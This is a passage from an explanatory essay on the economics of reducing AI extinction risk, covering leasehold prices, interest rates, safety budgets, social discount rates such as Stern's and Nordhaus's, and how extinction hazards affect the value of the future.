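In England and Singapore, people can buy a home permanently (a freehold) or for a fixed term that may run from 99 to 999 years (a leasehold). Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel compared sales of the two in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (2015) and found that leases of about 100 years sold for at least 10% less than otherwise identical freeholds.

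A freehold gives the owner everything that a 100-year lease does, plus the use of the home after the lease ends. So the 10% is what buyers pay now for benefits more than a century away. If rents grew at the same rate as buyers discounted them, nearly all of a freehold's value would lie beyond the first century. If the discount rate exceeds the growth of rents by 2.3 points a year, the share beyond 100 years is

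1 ÷ 1.023¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

The researchers concluded that buyers discount such distant rents at less than 2.6% a year. Cropper's median respondent discounted lives over the same period at a higher rate, 3.8%, although the two rates measure different things. Leaseholders may face ground rents and restrictions that freeholders do not, so discounting might not explain the whole price gap.

The low rate doesn't show that buyers care about the unborn. A buyer who cares about nobody after her own death may still pay extra for a freehold, because she can sell it in 20 years to someone who expects to sell it in another 20. The price shows that buyers expect somebody to want the home in the 2120s, but not that they would pay anything to ensure that people exist then.

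The price does give a little evidence of how safe buyers thought the world was. If the risk of extinction were 1% a year, the chance that anyone would be alive to live in the home after 100 years would be only about 37%. That risk alone would account for one percentage point of the 2.6% discount rate. Buyers who expected much more danger should have paid less for freeholds. But the sales were before 2014, when few home buyers can have been thinking about AI.

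### Interest rates

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish apply similar reasoning to bonds in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People have less reason to save now if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them. If many investors expected either outcome soon, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates after inflation would rise. When the three economists first made this argument in 2023, long-term rates were lower than such expectations would imply, which they took as evidence that markets did not expect such AI soon.

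A moderate risk of extinction from AI would be hard to see in interest rates. In simple models, the rate rises by the yearly chance of extinction. A 1% risk spread over a decade adds only 0.1 percentage points, and a 10% risk adds about 1 point. One extra point of expected economic growth could have the same effect as the 10% risk, and government borrowing or an ageing population could hide either effect. Even if rates clearly rose, an analyst could not tell from the rise whether investors feared AI or expected it to increase growth.

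It also would not show whether they cared about later generations. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares how extinction and a person's own death affect patience. A woman who may die young can still save for her children, so having children can partly or fully offset the effect of her own mortality. Extinction would kill the children too, so people should become more impatient when it is more likely, whether they are selfish or devoted to their grandchildren.

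In principle, comparing how people's saving responds to different risks could separate these motives. If people keep saving when their own risk of death rises but save less when the risk of extinction rises by the same amount, they are acting as if their heirs matter to them. Bond prices don't isolate this difference, and even evidence that did would concern people's own heirs more than humanity in general.

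Growiec and Prettner also conclude that a greater threat of extinction gives people less incentive to invest in avoiding it. This is plausible for research that would take 40 years to produce benefits, since people who expect to be dead by then gain little from it. It is less convincing for a measure that removes a large danger this year, because people discount such an early benefit very little. The paradox may explain some neglect of slow projects, but not why governments would pass up cheap and immediate ones.

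### What governments and donors spend

No official body publishes a total for spending on AI safety. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post written with the help of AI, claims a shortfall of more than three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000. Measured against Jones's lower figure of 1% of US GDP, this would put spending below about $290 million a year. The claim is worth checking but is not reliable evidence.

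Some public budgets are known. The British government announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, which is about 0.004% of the country's yearly GDP. Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. Neither amount is recent, and both leave out grants from other agencies, but they give a sense of scale:

| Amount for the United States | Dollars a year |
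|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, 15.8% of GDP | $4.6 trillion |
| Jones's lower figure, 1% of GDP | $290 billion |
| AI part of Shulman and Thornley's programme | up to $1 billion |
| Federal funding for the US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | up to $10 million |

Private spending is harder to count. AI companies employ safety researchers but don't publish comparable budgets, and much of the researchers' work also serves commercial purposes. For example, training a model to follow instructions may make it less dangerous, but it also makes the product easier to sell. If a company delays a release for extra tests, the lost revenue is a cost of safety that doesn't appear in a research budget.

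The missing total matters much more for the comparison with Shulman and Thornley than for the one with Jones. If all American spending on AI safety came to $3 billion a year, it would be three times what Shulman and Thornley ask for, but only about a hundredth of Jones's 1% of GDP. Jones's shares are also a weak benchmark, because his baseline budget falls to zero once people have to pay for all ten years of spending. A gap between actual budgets and 1% of GDP may therefore reflect an error in the model rather than a failure by governments.

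### Low concern, free riding or ignorance

Small private donations are poor evidence that people don't care much about AI risk, which is one possible explanation if spending really is too low. Donors get almost none of the benefit themselves. If Shulman and Thornley's AI programme just broke even, a $1,000 donation would buy safety worth a total of $1,000 to about 330 million Americans, and the donor's own share would be about 0.0003 cents.

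Countries also have the reason to free ride that Chevalier described. Using the OECD's VSLs, Americans' safety accounts for only about 13% of the monetary value of protecting everyone in the world. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a further incentive for competitors to cut corners on safety so that they can deploy their systems sooner. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed in 2023, expressed concern about catastrophic risks from advanced AI but did not commit any of them to a budget.

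Free riding between countries can't be the full explanation, though, because a US government that shared Shulman and Thornley's assumptions would fund their AI measures even if it counted only American lives. If it doesn't fund them, either it disagrees about how much the spending would reduce risk, or something else is preventing it.

Complete ignorance doesn't explain people's reluctance to pay either. In a 2023 YouGov poll that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause humanity's extinction, and about 60% supported a six-month pause in AI development. But people may know of the danger without knowing that anything useful can be done about it, and experts can't tell them how much a given budget would achieve. They can therefore consistently fear a catastrophe and refuse to pay for a remedy they don't expect to work.

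A mock referendum could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could tell every respondent that all households will pay the same tax, which removes the chance to free ride, and vary how much they say the programme will lower the risk. If most people vote yes at $100 a year, low concern does not explain low budgets. If they vote yes only when told that the programme is effective, doubts about its effectiveness are probably the main obstacle. If they vote no even when told that the risk reduction is large and certain, present people's WTP is low, however strongly they support regulation in polls.

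## The discount rate and whether later lives may count for less

An analyst can count people in 2126 directly, instead of relying on what people today would pay for their sake, but must still compare benefits a century away with costs now. Analysts usually do this with a social discount rate, and small differences in the rate have large effects over long periods. At 1.4% a year, a dollar due in 100 years is worth about 25 cents today. At 5.5%, it is worth about half a cent.

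### The Ramsey rule

Most economists who derive a discount rate from first principles start with Frank Ramsey, a British mathematician and philosopher who asked in 1928 how much a country should save. Suppose each person consumes c₀ this year and c₁ next year, and a planner wants to maximise

u(c₀) + u(c₁) ÷ (1 + ρ)

Here u is utility, as in Jones's model, and ρ is the rate of pure time preference, which gives less weight to next year's welfare only because it comes later. An extra dollar this year adds u′(c₀) to the total, and an extra dollar next year adds u′(c₁) ÷ (1 + ρ). If consumption grows, c₁ is larger than c₀, so the later dollar adds less even when ρ is zero.

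How much less depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Economists often assume that u′(c) = c^(−θ), where θ is the elasticity of marginal utility, the same number as in Growiec and Prettner's model. When consumption rises by 1%, an extra dollar loses about θ% of its value. If consumption per person grows at a rate g, the discount rate r that makes the planner indifferent between the two dollars is given by

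1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^θ

For small rates this is very close to

r = ρ + θg

which is the Ramsey rule. If ρ is 0.5%, θ is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 2.5%.

A positive ρ treats later welfare as less important. The θg term instead reflects that a dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. When θ is 2, a dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and the same would be true of a rich and a poor person alive today. If later people were going to be poorer than us, g would be negative and θg would increase the weight of their dollars.

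### Money, welfare and lives

Analysts discount money at the full rate r but welfare only at ρ. An analyst who sets ρ to zero can discount dollars at 3% and still treat a year of happiness in 2126 as equal to one in 2026. Lives are harder to treat this way because analysts doing cost-benefit analysis convert them into money with a VSL, then discount the money.

Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture considers a 5% discount rate applied to lives. At that rate, Christopher Columbus would be worth more than all 8 billion people alive today, and one person alive today would be worth more than 8 billion people living 500 years from now. The actual ratio over 500 years is even larger, at about 39 billion to one (1.05⁵⁰⁰). Leigh thinks that rates of 3% to 5% make sense for income but that few people would accept these conclusions about lives.

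This calculation assumes that the VSL stays the same for five centuries. But richer people pay more for safety, because they miss the money less. In the Ramsey model, a person's VSL is

VSL = utility of remaining life ÷ u′(c)

If the utility of a life stays constant while consumption grows, u′(c) falls by about θg a year and the VSL rises by θg a year. The analyst then discounts this rising amount at r, so the yearly fall in the value of a later life is

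(ρ + θg) − θg = ρ

The wealth effect cancels out and only pure time preference is left. If richer lives are also better lives, the VSL rises even faster and later lives lose less than ρ a year. With a 5% discount rate on money, the growth of the VSL changes Leigh's sum as follows:

| Yearly rise in the VSL | Lives in 500 years equal to one life today |
|---|---|
| 0% | 39 billion |
| 1% | 270 million |
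| 2% | 2 million |
| 4% | 120 |
| 5% | 1 |

The increase HHS projects for the next decade is about 1% a year, which is far too slow to cancel the growth part of a 5% discount rate. An analyst who used both would still give later lives very little weight.

Nobody can seriously forecast a VSL for 2526. If incomes grew by 2% a year until then, people would be about 20,000 times as rich as they are now. An analyst who doubts they will be that rich should not use 2% growth over the same period to justify the discount rate. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the British Treasury, describes a similar inconsistency in ordinary appraisals, where the discount rate assumes a different growth rate from the forecasts of a project's benefits.

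The same problem arises for other things that money cannot easily replace. In *An even sterner review*, Sterner and Persson (2008) studied how the value of future climate damage changes when goods without a market price become scarcer and more valuable relative to ordinary goods. Freeman and Groom recommend accounting for such changes by raising the value of the benefits and using the same discount rate for health, nature and everything else. For lives, this means using a VSL that rises with income, which also makes it easier to see how much of the remaining discount is pure time preference.

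### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern led a review for the British government that called for strong and immediate action on climate change. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that this conclusion depended on a near-zero discount rate and would not hold under a more conventional one.

Stern's rate of 1.4% is the sum of 0.1% for ρ and 1.3% for growth, with θ equal to 1. The 0.1% was an allowance for the chance of extinction, so he gave no weight to pure time preference in the strict sense. Economists usually break down Nordhaus's 5.5% as 1.5% for ρ plus 2 × 2%. The table moves from Stern's rate to Nordhaus's by changing one value at a time:

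| | ρ | θ | g | Discount rate | Value today of $1 due in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern's values | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 25 cents |
| With Nordhaus's ρ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 6.3 cents |
| With his θ as well | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | 1.8 cents |
| With his growth rate as well | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 0.5 cents |

Only about a third of the gap, 1.4 points out of 4.1, comes from ρ. The rest comes from θ and growth, which are multiplied together, so their separate shares depend on which of them is changed first. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives Nordhaus's long-term rate as 4.5%, which is what his ρ and θ produce if growth is 1.5%. At that rate, a dollar due in 100 years is worth 1.2 cents today, still only a twentieth of its value at Stern's rate.

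Even if everyone agreed that later welfare counts equally, most of the gap would remain. Quiggin (2006), in *Reviewing the Stern Review again*, criticised a *New York Times* article for implying that Stern hardly discounted money. Stern's ρ was close to zero, but he still discounted money because his calculations treated a loss of 1% of income as equally bad whenever it happens and whoever bears it. Since 1% of a richer person's income is more dollars, each of those dollars counts for less.

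The Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs Stern* also quotes an example that Nordhaus considered absurd. In it, scientists discover a wrinkle in the climate system that will cost the world 0.01% of its output every year from 2200 onwards. He calculated that Stern's assumptions would justify paying 15% of the world's consumption today, about $7 trillion, to prevent it.

The formula gives a payment of about 8% of a year's consumption to avoid a permanent 0.01% loss of consumption starting in 2200, which is huge for such a small loss. When θ is 1, losing 0.01% of consumption is equally bad in any year, apart from discounting by ρ. With ρ at 0.1%, a permanent loss starting now is as bad as 1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000 years of undiscounted losses, or 10% of a year's consumption, and the wait until 2200 reduces this to 8%. More than half of the total comes from losses after 2800.

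Someone can find this payment absurd and still believe that later welfare matters as much as ours. Raising θ to 2 while keeping ρ at 0.1% reduces the payment to about 0.05% of a year's consumption. People in 2200 would be about 12 times as rich as people today, and a higher θ gives their small losses very little weight. The example is therefore a better argument against Stern's θ than against his treatment of later generations.

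### Ethics or market returns

Stern based his rate mainly on ethical judgements. Nordhaus chose values for his model that would reproduce the returns people earn on their investments. In the simplest version of this method, ρ is whatever remains after the analyst subtracts the wealth effect from a market return:

ρ = r − θg

Nordhaus does not claim that this makes the existing distribution of income fair. He compares himself to a marine biologist, who can study how sea creatures eat without approving of it.

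One reason to use market returns is that the money for any project could be invested elsewhere. At a 5% return, $1 million becomes about $130 million in a century. A project that costs $1 million and gives people in 2126 benefits worth $50 million would leave them worse off than investing the money would. *Caring about the Distant Future* (Cowen 2007) discusses this argument as one of economists' standard defences of discounting.

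The argument for investing is good if somebody would make the investment and leave it alone for a century, and if money could make up for the loss. Neither is likely in an AI catastrophe. The argument also doesn't imply that people in 2126 matter less, since on this argument the investment is preferable because it does more for them. Cowen adds that analysts can adjust directly for later people's wealth, without a separate discount rate for time.

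The result also depends heavily on which return the analyst chooses. Suppose growth is 1.5% and θ is 1.25. A safe bond that pays 2% implies that ρ is about 0.1%, while a 5.5% return on private capital implies that it is about 3.6%. Part of the difference is a reward for taking risks, not a measure of impatience. The 2023 version of Nordhaus's climate model, which Freeman and Groom describe, accounts for risk separately. It adds half of a 5% risk premium to a safe rate of 2%, for a required return of about 4.5%, and sets ρ at 1% and θ at 1.5.

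Emmerling and colleagues (2025) used a different model with a safe rate of 1% and got a ρ of about 1.5%. Their safe rate was lower than Nordhaus's but their ρ was higher, so ρ also depends on the rest of the model. If the model is wrong about growth, taxes or risk, that error also affects ρ.

Markets also reflect only the choices of people alive today, especially rich people. Frikk Nesje (2024) found another reason why saving may understate concern for later generations. Someone who cares about the next generation as a whole is glad when a neighbour saves for the neighbour's own children, but the neighbour doesn't consider this when deciding how much to save. In Nesje's illustration, if people's concern for the next generation in other families is 10% to 20% stronger than their saving suggests, the right discount rate is 20% to 40% lower.

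Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's low rate but thought economists were much less sure than they seemed about which rate to use instead. Freeman and Groom treat market returns as a check on a discount rate, but not as a measurement of ρ. This seems right, because market returns measure what a government gives up by funding a project, but not how much the welfare of people in 2126 matters.

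### The case against pure time preference

Ramsey set ρ to zero. He called it "ethically indefensible" to give later enjoyments less weight than earlier ones and blamed the habit on a weak imagination. The economist Robert Solow accepted that individuals may be impatient, but thought that people deciding together for society should act as if ρ were zero.

Parfit argued that when a benefit or harm occurs doesn't matter morally in itself. Later benefits are often less certain, and the people who receive them may be richer. These are good reasons to give some later benefits less weight, but uncertainty and wealth correspond only roughly to the passage of time, so Parfit wanted to abandon the discount rate. If we knew that buried waste would leak in 2226 and kill one person, that death would be no less bad just because most predictions about 2226 are unreliable.

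Parfit and Cowen later wrote a joint paper against discounting. According to a summary by the blog Healthcare Economist, they calculated that at a 5% annual discount rate, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. The correct number is about 285 million, but that conclusion is about as hard to accept.

The philosopher John Broome distinguishes between discounting goods and discounting wellbeing. It can make sense to discount most goods, because a growing economy produces more of them and each one then adds less to people's wellbeing. But saving a life in 2126 presumably produces about as much wellbeing as saving one now. The same reasoning applies in the calculation above, where the VSL rises with income and the wealth effect cancels out.

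### Special ties

The economist Kenneth Arrow (1999) defended a positive ρ because he thought impartiality was not the only reasonable moral view. He thought a generation may give some priority to its own members, much as parents may favour their own children, while still having duties to later people. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that moral philosophers may have agreed that ρ should be zero partly because they neglected reasons of this kind.

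One of Parfit's two objections is that special ties do not justify discounting grave harms. A father may pay for his daughter's education and not a stranger's, but he may not poison a stranger's well to save money for his daughter's fees. This matters for AI because a company that builds a dangerous system puts later people at risk, rather than merely failing to help them.

Parfit also objects that ties do not keep weakening at a constant rate. Suppose people give their own children ten times as much weight as strangers, and this extra weight fades over a century. That is equivalent to a ρ of about 2.3% a year for 100 years and zero afterwards. Someone born in 2500 would count as much as someone born in 3000, because both would be strangers to us.

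Mogensen finds neither objection convincing. Even so, special ties would justify much less discounting over several centuries than a constant rate produces. A government that gives later Americans less weight because its citizens have weaker ties to them should presumably give less weight to living foreigners too, which many defenders of discounting would not want.

### How much impartiality would demand

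Arrow also worried that impartiality would require people to save far too much. Suppose a country earns a return r on all its capital and saves a share s of its income. Its capital, income and consumption then all grow at the rate g = sr. Putting this into the Ramsey rule gives

r = ρ + θsr

so the best share to save is

s = (r − ρ) ÷ (θr)

If ρ is zero, the optimal saving rate is 1 ÷ θ, whatever the return. People should save half of their income if θ is 2 and two-thirds if it is 1.5. With a 5.5% return, Nordhaus's values of ρ and θ give a saving rate of 36%, and Stern's give 98%. The world actually saves roughly a quarter of its income. An impartial planner would therefore ask the present generation to make large sacrifices for people who will be much richer.

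The model exaggerates the problem because it assumes that countries can invest any amount at the same return forever and that growth comes only from saving. If new technology will make later people richer anyway, they need less help from us. A planner who thinks poorer people are giving up too much for richer ones can also choose a higher θ. With θ at 4, the country should save 25% even if ρ is zero.

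A more direct reply is that there may be a limit to what one generation can be morally required to do. We could accept such a limit without believing that later welfare matters less. Freeman and Groom discuss a proposal by the philosopher Paul Kelleher to keep ρ at zero in the calculation and deal with unfair burdens on present people in a separate step. They worry that governments may not carry out that step reliably, and see a small positive ρ as a rough safeguard.

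They illustrate the choice with hospitals. If there is no growth or risk and ρ is zero, a planner is indifferent between a hospital today and an identical one in 140 or even 1,000 years, which seems odd for a government that has to decide what to build. If ρ is 0.5%, the planner prefers the hospital today and values it the same as two hospitals in 140 years. Freeman and Groom admit this is a blunt solution. The example may seem odd partly because we can't help doubting that anybody would build the later hospital, even though the example assumes no risk.

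A low ρ does not guarantee fairness to later people either. Freeman and Groom model an economy that depends on a finite resource. The economy could support constant consumption, but the plan that maximises discounted welfare eventually drives consumption towards zero, whether ρ is 1% or 3%. To ensure that no generation falls below some standard, a government has to impose that requirement separately.

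### Impatient citizens

Another argument for a positive ρ is that a democratic government should respect its citizens' preferences, including their impatience. The health economist James C. Robinson observed that theoretical economists were emphasizing this argument more as they came to treat the opportunity cost of public money as a separate question.

Parfit replies that whether a government may overrule voters who do not care about later people is a different question from whether those voters are right not to care. A government might have to follow the voters' wishes even if the voters are wrong, as it might on foreign aid. People who prefer to have their pleasures early are entitled to arrange their own lives that way, but this doesn't entitle them to decide when other people's welfare counts.

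Freeman and Groom also doubt that private impatience is the right thing to measure. In experiments with small payments over days or months, people can discount at rates of around 30% a year. At that rate, a dollar in 20 years is worth about half a cent today. The rates are usually much lower, often about 1% or less, when people choose on behalf of society. But the evidence is mixed, and Disque and colleagues (2026) found a pure time preference of about 4% even when people chose for society.

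Individuals also have a reason for impatience that does not apply to society, because they may die before the benefit arrives. Freeman and Groom imagine two societies of the same size in which everyone is equally well off. People die at 65 in the first and at 70 in the second, and a newborn replaces each person who dies. If a planner based ρ on individual mortality, the first society's future would count for less, even though just as many people would enjoy it and be just as happy. Human extinction would end the benefits, but an analyst can include the chance of extinction without any pure time preference.

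### Ranking endless futures

The remaining argument for a positive ρ is mathematical. Suppose that humanity lasts forever and that total welfare is 1 every year in one future and 2 every year in another. The second future is better, but without discounting both totals are infinite, so we can't rank them by adding up welfare.

The economists Tjalling Koopmans (1960) and Peter Diamond (1965) asked what a ranking of endless futures would look like if it met a few plausible conditions. For example, more should be better than less, delaying two futures by the same amount should not change which is better, and tiny changes to a future should not cause sudden jumps in its ranking. Koopmans found that any ranking that meets his conditions must have a positive ρ.

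Impartiality between generations can conflict with the principle that similar futures have similar values. Suppose a future contains no welfare except one unit in year n. Impartiality requires this unit to be equally valuable whatever n is. But as n increases, this future becomes more similar to one with no welfare at all, because the two are identical for longer. If similar futures must have similar values, the unit has to become almost worthless when it is far enough away.

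This is a real difficulty for impartiality, but it provides little support for the discount rates economists use, because any positive ρ avoids it. At a ρ of 0.0001% a year, a life in 500 years would still count for 99.95% of a life today. The difficulty also disappears if humanity's future is finite, however long it is.

The conditions can also be questioned. Broome pointed out that, under the condition that rules out sudden jumps, a future in which people consume almost nothing forever can rank above one in which they consume a decent amount today and exactly nothing afterwards. Freeman and Groom find this ethically dubious. Koopmans and Diamond proved that several attractive principles conflict, but someone who wants to keep impartiality can give up one of the others.

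### What experts recommend

In 2014 Drupp and colleagues wrote to 627 potential experts who had published on discounting in leading economics journals, and 185 of them gave numerical answers. The most common answer for ρ was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. About 38% chose a value between 0% and 0.1%, and the highest answer was 8%. The median for θ was 1, and the median forecast for growth was 1.6%.

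The experts agreed more about the discount rate itself. The median recommendation for projects that affect several generations was 2%, and more than three-quarters of the experts considered 2% acceptable. At that rate, a dollar due in 100 years is worth about 14 cents today. Many experts did not simply apply the Ramsey rule. Drupp and colleagues used the rule to calculate a rate from each expert's own values for ρ, θ and growth. These rates averaged 3.5%, while the rates the experts recommended averaged 2.3%. Experts who commented on uncertainty or environmental scarcity tended to recommend lower rates.

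The survey also asked how much weight governments should give to justice towards later generations and how much to expected market returns. On average, the experts gave justice about 62% of the weight, and 80% thought both mattered. An expert who considered only market returns would recommend a discount rate about 2 percentage points higher than one who considered only justice.

Nesje, Freeman and colleagues (2023) later put similar questions to philosophers. The philosophers' median value for ρ was zero, as one would expect from the literature, but their mean was 0.9%, not far below the economists' 1.1%, so at least some philosophers must support a substantial positive rate. One expert in the survey rejected both a zero rate and a positive rate, arguing that the first ignores the present generation even if it is the worst off and the second treats generations unequally.

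Freeman and Groom ran the newest survey in early 2026 for their review. Anybody could take part, and only 68 people gave a value for ρ. The median was again 0.5% overall, but 0.1% among nine invited academic experts. Respondents expected slower growth than the experts in 2014 did, with a median forecast of 1% a year over the next century. Together with the median ρ of 0.5% and the median θ of 1, this gives a discount rate of 1.5%, almost the same as Stern's. The rate has fallen since 2014 entirely because expected growth is lower.

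Freeman and Groom recommend a ρ of 0.5%, partly because it is the median in the 2014 survey of economists and in their own, and partly because the British Treasury already uses it. This is a reasonable compromise for a railway or a hospital, where the benefits mostly arrive within a few decades. It matters much more for lives in the distant future. If the VSL rises enough to cancel the wealth effect, a life in 500 years has the following weight:

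| Pure time preference | Who chose it | Weight compared with a life today |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Median philosopher | 100% |
| 0.1% | Median invited expert, 2026 | 61% |
| 0.5% | Median economist, 2014 | 8% |
| 1.1% | Mean of economists, 2014 | 0.4% |
| 1.5% | Nordhaus in the debate with Stern | 0.06% |

Freeman and Groom advise against repeating the calculations with ρ at zero because they think there are better ways to address concerns about later generations. But for a programme that protects people centuries from now, raising ρ from 0% to 0.5% cuts the value of a life in 2526 by more than 90%. Reporting only one of these results would hide a moral choice on which the experts disagree.

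## Uncertain discount rates and the chance that there is no future

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that an analyst unsure whether to use a high or a low discount rate should average the present values that the rates produce, instead of averaging the rates. Over a century, discounting at the midpoint rate badly undervalues later benefits.

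### Averaging values instead of rates

*Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of a discount rate that is equally likely to be 1% or 7% and never changes. The table shows the present value of a future $1,000 at each rate, with continuous compounding. The effective rate is the single rate that would give the average of the two present values.

| Years until payment | Value at 1% | Value at 7% | Average | Effective rate |
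|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $990 | $932 | $961 | 3.96% |
| 10 | $905 | $497 | $701 | 3.56% |
| 50 | $607 | $30 | $318 | 2.29% |
| 100 | $368 | $0.91 | $184 | 1.69% |
| 400 | $18 | $0.00 | $9 | 1.17% |

For 100 years, the calculation is

(e^(−0.01 × 100) + e^(−0.07 × 100)) ÷ 2 = (0.3679 + 0.0009) ÷ 2 = 0.1844

−ln(0.1844) ÷ 100 ≈ 1.7%

At the midpoint of 4%, the $1,000 would be worth $18, a tenth as much. The effective rate falls over time because the 7% case soon contributes almost nothing to the average. Weitzman proved that the effective rate eventually approaches the lowest possible rate, however unlikely that rate is. If the 1% rate had only a 10% chance, $1,000 due in 100 years would still be worth $38, compared with less than $2 at the average rate of 6.4%.

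The same averaging can apply to disagreement about pure time preference, ρ. Suppose an analyst thinks that 0% and 1.5% are equally likely to be right. Averaging the weights these rates imply gives a life in 500 years about half the weight of a life today, while using the midpoint rate of 0.75% gives it about 2% of that weight. Weitzman later averaged experts' opinions in this way, counting each opinion equally. Freeman and Groom note that other economists have questioned this equal treatment.

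A few experts can largely determine the answer. If one expert in 20 chooses a discount rate of zero, the weight of a later life can never fall below 5% of that of a present life, whatever rates the other 19 choose. This is easier to accept when the experts are forecasting interest rates than when they are making a moral judgement.

### The Weitzman-Gollier puzzle

The economist Christian Gollier noticed that averaging future values seems to give the opposite result. Suppose a safe project turns $1 today into $10 in 100 years. Under Weitzman's method, the $10 is worth $1.84 today, so the project is worthwhile. But $1 invested elsewhere would grow to $2.72 at 1% or $1,097 at 7%, an average of $550, which is far more than the project's $10. Gollier's effective rate is 6.3% at 100 years and rises towards 7%, the highest possible rate, over longer periods.

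Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, resolved the puzzle by considering how much a dollar is worth to the people who receive it. The solution is easiest to see when θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, is 1. In that case, people in the 7% world of their model consume 403 times as much after a century as people in the 1% world. An extra dollar is worth only 1/403 as much to them, so their $1,097 is worth the same as $2.72 in the poorer world.

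If the analyst weights the two outcomes accordingly, the alternative investment is equivalent to $5.42 instead of $550. Weitzman's method also requires a return of $5.42 ($1 ÷ 0.1844), so the $10 project passes both tests. For other values of θ, the analyst must also adjust for differences in what people consume today, but the two methods still agree and the effective rate still falls towards its lowest possible value.

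This answer to the puzzle is convincing, but it comes from a deliberately simple model in which people learn the true rate immediately after choosing whether to invest, and the rate then never changes.

### How long the uncertainty lasts

The effective rate falls only if high or low rates tend to persist. If the rate were set at random to 1% or 7% each year, high and low years would offset each other. The effective rate would stay at 3.96%, and $1,000 due in 100 years would be worth $19 instead of $184.

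*Discounting the Distant Future* (Newell and Pizer, 2000) used two centuries of US interest rates to estimate how much this matters, and concluded that persistent uncertainty justifies lower rates for distant years. Freeman and Groom found weaker support in British data from 1948 to 2024. The correlation between one year's consumption growth and the next year's was only 0.12, which could easily be due to chance. They still think the general case for declining rates is strong, and 80% of the people they surveyed agreed that the rate should depend on how long a project lasts.

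People can also be unsure about long-run average growth, which is hard to infer from yearly fluctuations. Cropper and colleagues consider a case in which average growth is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, θ is 2 and ρ is zero. The effective discount rate falls from 3.7% today to 2% after 300 years. This decline greatly affects the value of later money but has much less effect on the value of later lives. If the VSL rises enough to cancel the wealth effect, it does so whether growth is fast or slow, and later lives are discounted only for ρ and the chance of survival.

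Some people would let ρ decline over time, since they accept impatience about their own lives but not about the welfare of later generations. Freeman and Groom show that this can lead to inconsistent plans. Suppose the discount rate is 2.5% for the next 30 years and 2% after that, because ρ falls from 0.5% to zero. A payment of £125 in 50 years is then worth £39.60 today, slightly more than the £38.70 value of £100 in 40 years. Thirty years later, a new generation applies the 2.5% rate to its own next 30 years. It values the £100 at about £78 and the £125 at £76, so it wishes the previous generation had chosen the £100.

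### Extinction as a reason to discount

Even someone who sets ρ to zero can give later benefits less weight because humanity may not survive to enjoy them. Suppose the hazard rate, h, is the yearly probability of extinction and stays constant. The chance of surviving t years is then about e^(−ht). If every year of human life on Earth has the same total value v, the expected value of the future is the sum over all later years:

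∫₀^∞ v × e^(−(ρ + h)t) dt = v ÷ (ρ + h)

When ρ is zero, the future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare if the hazard is 0.1% and 100 years if it is 1%. Pure time preference narrows this difference, and with ρ at 0.5% the values are 167 and 67 years.

Uncertainty about the hazard has the same effect as uncertainty about the discount rate. If h is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1% and ρ is zero, the future is worth (1,000 + 100) ÷ 2 = 550 years. Averaging the hazards first gives 0.55%, and a future worth only 182 years. Using the average hazard therefore gives too little weight to the chance that the world is fairly safe.

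### When the programme changes the hazard

Putting the chance of extinction into the discount rate works well for a railway, because passengers in 2126 can benefit only if they exist, and the railway won't affect whether humanity survives. But the main purpose of an AI safety programme is to reduce that chance.

Suppose the hazard is 1% a year and a programme would permanently lower it to 0.9%. An analyst who keeps a fixed 1% in the discount rate would compare v a year without the programme to v a year with it. Both are worth 100 years, so the programme appears to do nothing for later people. The correct comparison, with ρ at zero, is

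v ÷ 0.009 − v ÷ 0.01 ≈ 111v − 100v = 11v

The programme adds 11 years of the whole world's welfare, but only about one year if the lower hazard lasts just ten years. How long a safety measure works can therefore matter as much as how well it works. A technical discovery may help for centuries, but a later government can repeal a regulation.

AI might instead be dangerous only once, as in Jones's model. Suppose there is a one-off 1% chance of extinction, which a programme cuts to 0.9%, and survivors then face a hazard of 0.1% a year. The calculation becomes

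- **Without the programme:** 0.99 × 1,000v = 990v
- **With the programme:** 0.991 × 1,000v = 991v

The gain is one year of the world's welfare. If survivors instead faced a hazard of 1% a year, the same cut would be worth only a tenth of a year, because another disaster would probably cut their future short.

Assuming a constant hazard can also distort the estimated value of projects unrelated to AI. A 10% risk that ends within a decade is roughly 1% a year for ten years, and it should reduce the expected value of a bridge in 2126 by 10%. An analyst who adds 1% a year to the discount rate forever would reduce that value by 63%.

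It is better for the discount rate to include only hazards that the programme can't affect, such as a volcanic eruption when the programme concerns AI. The analyst can then estimate the chance of surviving AI separately, with and without the programme. This requires an estimate of how much the programme lowers the risk, which nobody has measured, but the result would at least depend on the size of that reduction.

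### When other dangers remain

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that believing extinction is likely can undermine the belief that preventing it is enormously valuable, although people who hold the first belief often hold the second. He starts from a model by Ord in which each century has value v and the risk of extinction per century, r, is constant. The future is then worth v(1 − r) ÷ r, which is the value of four centuries if r is 20% and of 999 centuries if r is 0.1%.

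Suppose people remove a fraction f of this century's risk but leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Those who survive can expect welfare worth v ÷ r, counting the century they have just secured. The gain is

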